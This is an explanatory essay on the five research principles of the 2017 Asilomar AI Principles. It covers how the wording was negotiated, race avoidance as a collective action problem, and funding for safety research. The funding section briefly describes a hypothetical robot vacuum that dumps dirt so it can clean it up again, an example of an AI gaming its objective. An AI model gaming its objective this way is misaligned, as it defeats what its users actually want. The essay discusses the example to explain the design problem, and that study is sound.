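# Race avoidance and research culture in the Asilomar AI Principles

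## What are the five research principles?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, prepared a draft for a conference it held in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the central California coast. The participants argued over the wording, and FLI then put the result online for anyone to sign. Five of the principles concern research itself. They cover what it should aim at, whether AI funding should also cover work on keeping AI beneficial, how researchers should deal with policymakers, and how people competing to build AI should treat one another. The last of the five, Race Avoidance, is a single sentence on what rival teams should do so that none of them skimps on safety.

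### FLI and the conference

FLI launched in May 2014 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to its *Our history* page. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist there. The institute works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, and its *About us* page gives its mission as steering such technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life". In January 2015 it brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people from economics, law and ethics, and published an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million that year, GeekWire reported, and FLI started a grant programme for AI safety research. By the time of Asilomar, 37 grant recipients had work to present.

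The Asilomar conference followed the one in Puerto Rico. FLI wanted to "discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist" (*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). Tegmark also wanted a bolder text than the 2015 letter, which he complained "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial (FLI's *2017 Annual Report*, 2018). He wrote that the new principles had "real teeth" because they named three subjects that many researchers had preferred to avoid: recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly making itself more capable), superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) and existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival).

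Some researchers had been reluctant to show an interest in AI safety. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by an attendee, describes the conference as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The audience warmly received a talk that urged researchers to stop treating the field as taboo. The speaker told of a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everybody else.

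The private event ran from 3 to 8 January. It began with a two-day workshop for FLI's grant recipients, followed by the main conference, which lasted two and a half days and had 146 attendees. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, describes a programme that covered economics on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday morning. Geneticists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss whether their work might harm the world, as Metz (2018) noted in the *New York Times* article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

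### The wording

FLI kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, and arranged them in three groups. Principles 1 to 5 are grouped under "Research Issues". Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover matters such as privacy, human control over AI and the sharing of its benefits. The last five, "Longer-term Issues", are about catastrophic risks and AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017.

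These are the five research principles, from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

1. Research Goal. Researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence".
2. Research Funding. Investment in AI should come with money for research on making sure that its use is beneficial. That includes hard questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics and social studies.
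3. Science-Policy Link. AI researchers and policymakers should have a "constructive and healthy exchange".
4. Research Culture. The people who research and develop AI should have "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency".
5. Race Avoidance. The teams that build AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

At the conference, "beneficial" AI meant AI whose effects are good for people, as opposed to AI that is merely more capable. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that developers should think about the ramifications of their tools, "rather than just making the tools better, stronger, and faster".

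The funding principle comes with four sample questions. The first is how to make future AI systems robust, so that they do what people want without malfunctioning or being hacked. The second is how automation can make society richer while people keep their resources and sense of purpose. The third is how to make legal systems fairer and more efficient, so that they keep pace with AI and manage its risks. The fourth is which values AI should be aligned with, and what legal and ethical status it should have. The first three also appeared, in nearly the same words, as session headings in the conference programme, so FLI was asking investors to fund further work on topics from its own conference.

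Race Avoidance, the fifth principle, is the only one whose grammatical subject is a group of people with something to do. The other four describe a desirable state of affairs (a goal, a flow of money, an exchange, a culture) and do not specify who should bring it about. Under Race Avoidance, the teams that build AI must cooperate "actively", so it is not enough for each team to manage its own conduct.

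The race-avoidance principle does not define the safety standards that teams should protect. According to Gizmodo, no formal safety regulations or standards bound AI research at the time, so teams had no agreed standard to meet. Corner-cutting therefore has to mean doing less safety work than a developer would otherwise think right, in order to finish sooner or more cheaply than a rival. The rivals here are companies and laboratories. Principle 18 addresses an arms race between states, but only in lethal autonomous weapons, as the Future of Life Institute (2017) pointed out in a note that March.

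### Publication and signatures

The full list came out on 30 January 2017, according to the *Newsweek* report *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (Cuthbertson, 2017). Some of the text may have been public earlier. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) post about the discussions at Asilomar is dated 18 January and quotes several principles word for word, although FLI has evidently edited the page since.

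The web page for the principles has a different date, 11 August 2017. This cannot be the release date, because newspapers and websites were discussing the text more than six months earlier. Other dates on the same website are also later than the events they record. For example, FLI presented an open letter on banning nuclear weapons to United Nations delegates in March 2017, but FLI lists the letter under June 2018.

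The principles gathered signatures quickly at first. GeekWire counted more than 800 by the end of January 2017, and *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and dated 31 January, put the number above 1,500. A little later, Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I.* reported 892 signatures from AI or robotics researchers and 1,445 from other people. Growth then slowed, and a version of the Future of Life Institute's page from after September 2025 lists 5,720 signatures. That is far fewer than the 31,810 that the institute's list of open letters gives for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems.

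The early signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. They signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not commit DeepMind. FLI sorts its signatories into AI and robotics researchers and "other endorsers", with no heading for companies.

### Rivals and the collective action problem

Many of the people who would have to cooperate were at Asilomar. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google that had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. Eric Schmidt and Peter Norvig came from Google itself. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found in 2015. Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic. Musk attended too, as both a sponsor of the conference and a backer of OpenAI. The speakers and panellists also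 included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, Guru Banavar of IBM, Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Tom Gruber of Apple. Most participants were American or European, and Slate Star Codex noted that they had far fewer contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

These companies had good reason to hurry, because the teams that develop a technology first gain the money, prestige and market power. Conn (2017) made this point in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, when FLI took up the Race Avoidance principle that August. Such a race can become a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting alone although all would do better by holding back together.

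Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to launch competing AI products in a market worth $100 million a year, and proper safety testing takes six months. If both test, they split the market and make $50 million each. If only A tests, B launches first and takes $80 million, leaving A with $20 million. But untested products cause accidents, so suppose also that these accidents cost the company responsible $15 million on average.

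| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A $50m, B $50m | A $20m, B $65m |
| A skips the tests | A $65m, B $20m | A $35m, B $35m |

If B tests, A makes $50 million by testing and $65 million by skipping. If B skips, A makes $20 million by testing and $35 million by skipping. A makes more by skipping in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both companies skip the tests, even if neither is reckless or ill-informed, and each makes $35 million. If both had tested, each would have made $50 million and their products would have been safer.

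Slate Star Codex's report on the conference described a version of the two-company example with far higher stakes. Some of the political scientists and lawyers there were thinking about races to build AI. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence, and the first to reach it gains an enormous advantage, both will probably skip safety testing.

It also explains why appealing to each developer's conscience would not be enough. If A alone is careful, it drops to $20 million and B still sells its untested product. The companies can reach the better outcome only if both hold back, and each will want some assurance that the other is doing so.

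The Asilomar AI Principles do not supply that assurance. They are voluntary, and a developer who breaks them faces no penalty. FLI described them as "aspirational goals" in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Gizmodo pointed out that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates and did not call for oversight by governments or other institutions. Tegmark saw "real teeth" in the principles, but he was referring to what they mentioned. In the example, B could sign the principles alongside A, skip the tests and still make its $65 million.

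Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who took part in the conference, thought such a list could still work. He told Gizmodo that norms shape behaviour even without legal punishment. As an example, he said the United States had never joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but abided by the ban because breaking such a strong norm would have had severe political and economic consequences. Gizmodo's reporter doubted that norms would restrain a company whose AI was producing unprecedented profits.

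In the example, skipping the tests is worth $15 million more to each company than running them, whatever the other company does. For Lin's argument to work, public condemnation would have to cost a company more than that, and the public would first have to find out that the company had skipped the tests. Safety testing happens inside a company, and in 2017 a developer that cut it short had no duty to tell anyone.

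## How was the wording negotiated?

Before the conference, FLI compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage AI, starting from published reports on the technology's opportunities and threats. It looked for overlaps and simplifications, and reduced the list to a set of principles. It then surveyed the participants, who suggested improvements and further principles, and FLI revised the list heavily in response.

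At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the new list, improved some principles, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version, and kept 23 principles that had at least 90% support. This sequence comes from the Future of Life Institute's own account, which does not credit any of the wording to a particular person or group.

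### Where the first list came from

FLI had used much the same process for its 2015 Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark (2017) recalled in *Life 3.0* that the organisers collected ideas for AI safety research from around the world, asked for feedback as the list grew, and took a document to the meeting for the participants to improve and finish. Almost everyone there signed an open letter supporting such research. But the document was a list of research topics, and a researcher who disliked one could work on another. Some of the 2017 principles were about how the people negotiating them should behave, so those people had more to object to.

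FLI has not named the reports it used. *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) quotes Lin, a philosopher, calling the list "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. Lin mentioned proposals from Stanford University, the White House and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

Another source was probably the *Tenets* of the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016 to work out good practice in the field. According to the *Tenets*, the Partnership's members strive to create "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers". The Research Culture principle calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. Principle 14, on sharing the benefits of AI, is an even closer match, sharing the eight-word phrase "benefit and empower as many people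 as possible" with the first tenet.

The tenets came first. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) mentioned all eight more than three months before Asilomar, and quoted the opening of the sixth exactly as it appears on the Partnership's website. Conn's *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016) listed Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as co-chair of the Partnership and Francesca Rossi of IBM as one of its leaders, and both also sat on the scientific organising committee for Asilomar. FLI's account of the drafting does not mention the Partnership, but coincidence seems unlikely.

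If FLI did borrow the eighth tenet, its wording changed in an important way. The tenet begins with "We strive", so the companies in the Partnership took on the job themselves. The Asilomar version says only that such a culture "should be fostered", without saying who should foster it. The organisers may have made that change when they compiled the list, because "we" in a text for thousands of signatories would no longer refer to just the six companies. A breakout group could also have made it.

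None of the eight tenets mentions races, rivals or competition, so the first version of the Race Avoidance principle did not come from them.

### At the tables

The conference programme scheduled two hours of breakout sessions straight after lunch on both Friday and Saturday. It did not list their topics, but the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that groups had used breakout sessions to discuss principles they could all agree on. Even if a group spent both sessions on the principles, it had four hours for a list that ended up with 23 items, or about ten minutes for each, though the groups may have divided the list. Both sessions came before the Sunday morning talks on law, policy and ethics.

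Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex recalled a lunch session at which people could change the wording and decide which principles they supported. He thought most of the proposed principles were "generic platitudes", such as the idea that everybody should benefit from AI, and he found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them.

Reactions varied widely between tables. Some of Alexander's friends reported that people rolled their eyes at the whole project, and others that people became deeply invested in it. At his own table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion, encouraged debate and led the group to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious before a consensus emerged.

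Alexander did not write about what any table disagreed on. The conference had a policy against describing who said what, so that people would not worry about how others might report their words. FLI called this the "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement. Conn explained that FLI would post talks and slides only with the speaker's approval. FLI had gone further in Puerto Rico by banning journalists. Tegmark wrote in his book that FLI did this because it wanted to build consensus by highlighting common ground, while the media had an incentive to highlight divisions.

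Such a policy lets people who work for rival companies try out an idea or change their minds without having it reported later. It also means that the public saw the sentences the participants agreed on but almost nothing of the argument that came before.

### The 90% rule

A high threshold for support affects which wording survives. In an invented example, 100 people vote on two versions of the race principle. Under the strong version, a team must hold back a new AI system until a rival has checked its safety tests. Under the weak version, teams should cooperate on safety. People can vote for both.

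| Voters | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 79 who want outside checks and accept the weak version as a start | Yes | Yes |
| 3 who want outside checks and think the weak version is empty | Yes | No |
| 18 who refuse to show their work to a rival | No | Yes |
| **Total in favour** | **82** | **97** |

The strong version fails and the weak one passes, although 82 of the 100 voters preferred the strong one. If a simple majority were enough, both versions would pass, and the strong one would win a run-off by 82 votes to 18. With a 90% threshold, any 11 voters can block a sentence. The easiest way to win them over is to remove whatever they dislike or choose a word that each side can interpret differently. A reader of the final list would learn that the weak version had at least 90% support, but not that most voters preferred the strong one.

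The rule can also eliminate a principle entirely. If 11 of the people who wanted outside checks, instead of 3, had rejected the weak version as empty, it would have had 89 votes and the list would have had no race principle.

Conn's list of attendees at the real conference has 157 names, slightly more than the attendance figure of 146. If everyone on it answered the final survey, a principle needed 142 supporters, and 16 people could block it. The conference programme names 19 speakers and panellists who worked for DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Apple or Baidu, some of whom also had academic posts. Together they could have stopped any version of the race principle. Nothing suggests that they voted as a bloc, but FLI could not easily have passed a sentence that most of them found unacceptable. Their votes also made the result more meaningful, because if nearly everyone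 in the room supported the race principle, so did at least some of the people whose behaviour it was about.

These figures depend on how many people replied, which FLI has not disclosed. It also has not explained whether abstentions counted, or what it did when two versions of the same principle both reached 90%. Blue and Hogan (2024) object in *Getting democracy wrong* that the invitation-only process left out the public, and they put attendance at over 1,000. That cannot be right, because FLI's list of attendees is far shorter.

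The three controversial subjects that Tegmark was proud of naming (recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk) all met the threshold, and some of the language about them is strong. Under one principle quoted by GeekWire, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The five research principles always use "should" instead, possibly because they included the race principle, which applied to work that many attendees would return to after the conference. Nobody at Asilomar had built an AI that could rapidly improve itself, so a strict rule about one would not have restricted their work in 2017.

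A sentence could also win broad support because people read different things into it. Under the Capability Caution principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, as there is no consensus on them. Two attendees later gave the Future of Life Institute opposite reasons for endorsing it:

- Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed because he was against unjustified assumptions of any kind. But the principle bothered him, as it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He thought this was a distraction from problems such as job loss.
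- Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that.

Both men were commenting on the finished text, so their comments don't show how either of them voted. The comments do show that a shared endorsement can reveal little about what people believe. Alexander had a similar suspicion about the whole conference, which he thought did a great job of convincing everyone that they all valued research on aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

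At least one organiser, Aguirre, was happy with some vagueness. When Gizmodo called the word "beneficial" vague, as others have, he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." A precise definition might have lost the support of some developers.

### What is known about the five research principles

FLI has published the final text of the research principles and reported that each had at least 90% support, but it has not published the drafts, competing versions, failed proposals or vote counts for each principle. The race principle may have passed unanimously or with 15 people against it. Outsiders also can't tell whether "safety standards" was a hard-won compromise or the first phrase anyone suggested.

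FLI's account of the process used to be longer. Its February 2017 newsletter quoted two passages from the original post that are no longer on the page. In one, the organisers described "a palpable sense of shared mission" at the conference, and in the other they hoped that the principles would lead to "vigorous discussion". The current page also says that the principles "have since become" very influential, a remark that must have been added after January 2017. The surviving quotations are about the mood of the meeting and the organisers' hopes, so they do not show how the wording was negotiated.

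The Research Funding principle allows the nearest thing to a comparison between an earlier text and the final one, because three of its sample questions echo the conference programme in different words. The programme's question about automation was how it could increase prosperity "without leaving people lacking income or purpose". In the final text, as reproduced in a legislative resolution on LegiScan, "income" has become "resources", a broader word that could include public services or a share in a company. The programme's question about law covered international treaties and algorithms as well as legal systems. The final version covers only legal systems but adds the task of managing the risks of AI. The programme's question about robustness referred to AI that was "more robust than today's". The principle refers to "highly robust" AI, which is a higher bar if today's systems are poor.

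The programme was not a draft of the principles, so these differences do not prove that anyone at Asilomar argued for them. An organiser could have made all three changes alone. Still, the changes show that somebody rewrote the questions with some care and did not always weaken them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 15 interviews that FLI conducted about the principles. Twelve of the interviewees are on the list of people at the conference, but Susan Craw, John C. Havens and Susan Schneider are not, so their comments are evidence of how the text was received rather than how it was negotiated. The same is true of most of what the other twelve said, because FLI was asking them about sentences it had already settled.

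Rossi had helped to organise the conference, but she told FLI that on aligning AI with human values she would be "even more general than what you've written". She wanted the principle to cover systems that work closely with people as well as highly autonomous ones. Either she had not pressed the point at Asilomar or she had not persuaded enough people, but the interview does not make clear which.

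The final list kept race avoidance and research culture as separate principles, but Lin told Conn that he "would lump race avoidance into the research culture", since rivals would need a cooperative culture before anyone could get them to avoid a race. He attended the conference and may have argued for this there, or he may have thought of it in the three months before his interview was published.

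## What did the principles on goals and funding ask developers to do?

The first two Asilomar principles, Research Goal and Research Funding, set a goal for AI research and called for money to pursue it, but neither asked developers to do anything an outsider could check. FLI had campaigned for both ideas since January 2015 through its open letter and grants.

### The 2015 letter

The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), described a cycle that had begun as AI moved out of the laboratory. Small improvements in performance had become worth large sums of money, so people invested more in research, which led to further improvements. The signatories did not object to this cycle, but they asked for research on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making it more capable. They saw this as an expansion of the field, which had so far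 focused largely on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". Face recognition is neutral in this sense because the same program can be used to find a lost child or a dissident.

Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter. The earliest signatories included Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind, LeCun of Facebook, and Norvig and Sutskever of Google. All six went to Asilomar two years later, so they already knew the term "beneficial". But the Research Goal principle went further than the letter, which called for work on benefit as well as capability. The principle makes benefit the goal of AI research as a whole. Read literally, it applies even to researchers who work only on making programs run faster.

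The letter came with a list of research priorities, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published as a paper under the same title. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The three wanted AI to be beneficial to society and also "robust", meaning that people could count on the benefits. They divided the computer science into four problems:

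- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- Security: stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: letting people correct the system once it is running.

The problem of validity makes "beneficial" hard to define. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. An engineer could formally prove that the robot follows its instructions perfectly, but not that the instructions are good, because, as Russell and colleagues pointed out, "beneficial" has no formal definition to check them against.

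Some developers knew about this difficulty before Asilomar. Hassabis and Horvitz, among many others, gave feedback on *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), according to a footnote in its January 2015 version.

### Undirected and beneficial

The principle contrasts beneficial intelligence with "undirected" intelligence, but the two words are not opposites. A researcher who writes a pattern-finding program with no use in mind may give hospitals a better way to read scans, and a team with a clear goal can build a program to defraud pensioners.

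It is also unclear whether "undirected" describes the researchers or the AI. Researchers may lack direction if they build something without asking what it is for, which fits the 2015 letter's remark about neutral techniques. The word could also describe an AI that nobody can steer. A Chinese translation of the Future of Life Institute's text, on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, uses this second meaning and contrasts beneficial intelligence with intelligence that is not under human control. A company that tightly controls its AI would have avoided undirected intelligence in the Chinese version, but perhaps not in the English one.

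Yampolskiy, the Louisville computer scientist, thought undirected AI would turn out badly. He told Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that an AI could have infinitely many possible goals, and that those compatible with humanity's are "a very narrow target in a vast sea". A developer who does not aim for compatible goals will therefore almost certainly miss them.

The weak point in this argument is that developers do not pick goals at random. They build things that people will pay for, which rules out most of the useless or hostile possibilities before anyone considers the welfare of humanity. But commercial pressure is a poor guide when customers will pay for products that harm somebody else, or when a system may pursue something slightly different from what its buyer asked for. A buyer who notices this in a vacuum cleaner can return it, but Yampolskiy was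 worried about superintelligence, which a buyer might not be able to return.

Other people Conn interviewed agreed with the principle but disagreed about its wording. Lin thought "beneficial" needed a definition, because it means different things to different people and it is rare to benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an IEEE initiative on the ethics of AI, loved the word because anyone who uses it has to work out who will benefit and what they are putting first. Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University found "undirected" a strange choice and would have led with the beneficial part, which she considered better defined.

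Lin and Havens both saw that the word "beneficial" leaves open whose benefit counts. Suppose a program lets a factory run with half its staff. The owners benefit, and so do customers if prices fall, but the workers who lose their jobs do not. Havens would expect the developer to say whom the program is meant to benefit. The principle doesn't require that, so the developer can call the program beneficial without mentioning the workers.

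### Toolmakers and bridge builders

Conn also discussed whether developers are responsible for what other people do with their products. She thought AI researchers were still too willing to believe they were not. For a long time they had been trying just to get their programs to work, and the results were too limited to threaten anybody.

Russell compared this attitude to that of a civil engineer who designs a bridge and lets someone else worry about whether it stays up. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, argued that people who help make enormously powerful tools should not be neutral about their use. If they always treat misuse as somebody else's problem, he said, those who are already powerful will end up with the technology and use it to gain more power.

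Russell's bridge comparison supports a narrower duty than the one Greene had in mind. Engineers are responsible for whether a bridge stays up, but nobody blames them when bank robbers drive across it. The comparison is therefore a good argument for robust AI, which does what its makers intended. Greene wanted developers to consider how people might misuse their work as well.

Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool, but a company usually knows something about its customers, and it can refuse to sell to some of them or limit what its product will do. Greene's claim is more convincing for harms that a developer can predict and prevent at a reasonable cost. The principle doesn't distinguish those harms from others, and it doesn't mention customers.

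A developer could agree with Russell and Greene without changing what it did. According to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, OpenAI's articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legally binding duty. OpenAI therefore already had the goal in the Research Goal principle. How much a developer spends on its priorities is a better test of them, and the second principle is about spending.

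### How much money, and whose?

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles say that investments in AI "should be accompanied by funding" for research on its beneficial use. They don't specify how much funding, who should pay for it or by when.

The principle on funding doesn't specify how much money should accompany an investment in AI, who should provide it, or when. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI could satisfy it by spending $1 million on safety research, or 0.01% as much, or by spending $3 billion. It could also spend nothing and cite a charity's grant, or promise to start funding research in ten years.

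The Chinese translation fills one of these gaps by indicating that investors should pay. Part of the money they invest in AI should go to research on its beneficial use, but the translation doesn't specify how much.

The principle also leaves room for argument about what counts as safety research. One of its sample questions is about making AI robust. Customers want all their software to be reliable and secure, so a company could count a good deal of ordinary product work as safety research.

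The 2015 paper helps explain why the principle doesn't include a number. Russell and colleagues had asked only for a "modest investment" in research on the risks of very capable AI. They argued that the chance of building AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks only had to be more than negligible to justify this, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without having to believe a fire is likely. To show how badly experts can misjudge such chances, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

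This is a good argument for spending something, but it does not establish how much. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster and a research programme would cut it to 0.5%. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the programme is worth up to $50 million. If it would cost $10 trillion, the programme is worth up to $50 billion. People who disagreed about the cost of a disaster could vote for the same principle as long as it included no figure.

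The insurance analogy also fails because a homeowner who pays the premium receives the money after a fire, whereas a developer that funds safety research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. The developer will therefore tend to fund too little of it.

### FLI's grants

Musk announced his $10 million in January 2015, after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the letter. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Musk advised. Tegmark told a reporter that July that until then "all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent" (Carrier Management, 2015). He was exaggerating, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff had signed the letter, was already working on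 AI safety, but earlier funding for such work had been small.

The first round paid for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications, as Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported. They shared about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 each. FLI had planned to give away about $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. The projects covered much of what the Research Funding principle would later ask for:

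- Three teams worked on AI that learns what people want by watching them.
- A researcher at MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values.
- A Stanford economist looked at how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial.
- Another project was about keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control".

FLI announced a second round of grants in December 2017, eleven months after Asilomar. Its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), quoted the first two principles and said the grants would serve them. It offered roughly $50,000 to $400,000 per project for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all mental tasks. FLI expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and closely related fields.

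The call was much stricter than the principle about which research counted. A project had to make AI more robust or beneficial "as opposed to the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI also warned applicants against "fishing for money", meaning presenting their usual research as if it fit the theme. It would reject such proposals, and outside experts would review the rest. No one reviews companies this way when they say they follow the Research Funding principle.

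Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that ten projects received a total of $2 million in July 2018, in grants ranging from $78,289 to $276,000. Two grants directly concerned how rival developers behave. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on the governance of AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would give competitors in an AI race a reason to keep a safety agreement.

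The two rounds came to about $9 million, most of it from Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy. A company with a $10 billion AI budget could have paid for both with less than 0.1% of one year's spending.

FLI intended its grants to fund long-term or speculative work that would otherwise not happen, not to replace corporate spending. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for corporate research funding. The programme produced research, including more than 40 papers from the first round, but it got philanthropists to pay for this work rather than companies.

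### A third, or a fifth

Later proposals did name a figure. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the paper.

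The new proposal went well beyond the "modest investment" of 2015, naming both an amount and who should pay it. The fraction looks like a rule of thumb, since the proposal justified it by the stakes and described it as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. It defined safety broadly, including tests for dangerous abilities and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Like the Asilomar AI Principles, the proposal was voluntary.

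In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years. Compute is the processing power used to train AI models and run experiments. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised share might be worth more than $1 billion, over a hundred times as much as FLI's two grant rounds.

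OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team had an amount, a provider and a deadline, all of which the Research Funding principle lacked. But OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

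Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Farrow and Marantz later reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share of the company's compute at between 1% and 2%. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic.

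Most of these sources are anonymous, but Leike made his complaint under his own name, and two sets of reporters working two years apart heard similar accounts. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It has disputed that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

The wording of the promise made it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that last reading, the team's reported share was on schedule when OpenAI shut the team down.

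The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. And OpenAI had promised the compute to aligning superintelligence, a problem on which it expected "many teams" to work, so it could have counted other people's research toward the promise.

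None of this does much to defend OpenAI, because the people who were supposed to use the compute asked for more and did not get it. Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". A numerical target improves on the Asilomar wording only if someone specifies what the percentage is measured against and publishes the result each year.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

Anthropic published a figure of this kind in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took up about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. This is the best recent evidence of how much a leading developer devotes to safety, although it covers one company for one week. Anthropic made the estimate itself, but said in *Measurements for understanding the pace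 of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

The 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out Anthropic's spending on staff. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the figure does not measure its whole safety effort. This is a fair point, since a safety researcher may spend a month reading a model's outputs and use little compute.

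It probably does not close the gap with the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues asked for. Compute accounts for most of what AI companies spend, according to the title of a 2026 Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If a company spent $6 billion of a $10 billion research budget on compute and gave safety work 6% of that compute, safety would get $360 million. To reach a third of the whole budget, the company would also have to spend almost $3 billion of the remaining $4 billion on safety, or about three-quarters of its spending on salaries and all other research costs.

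A competitor's decisions may also affect the figure. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier AI, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged.

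## What was the link between scientists and policymakers for?

The third principle, Science-Policy Link, calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. It is the only research principle that involves people who can make rules for every developer. Rival companies that do not trust each other may need such rules, because a government can penalise any company that cuts corners.

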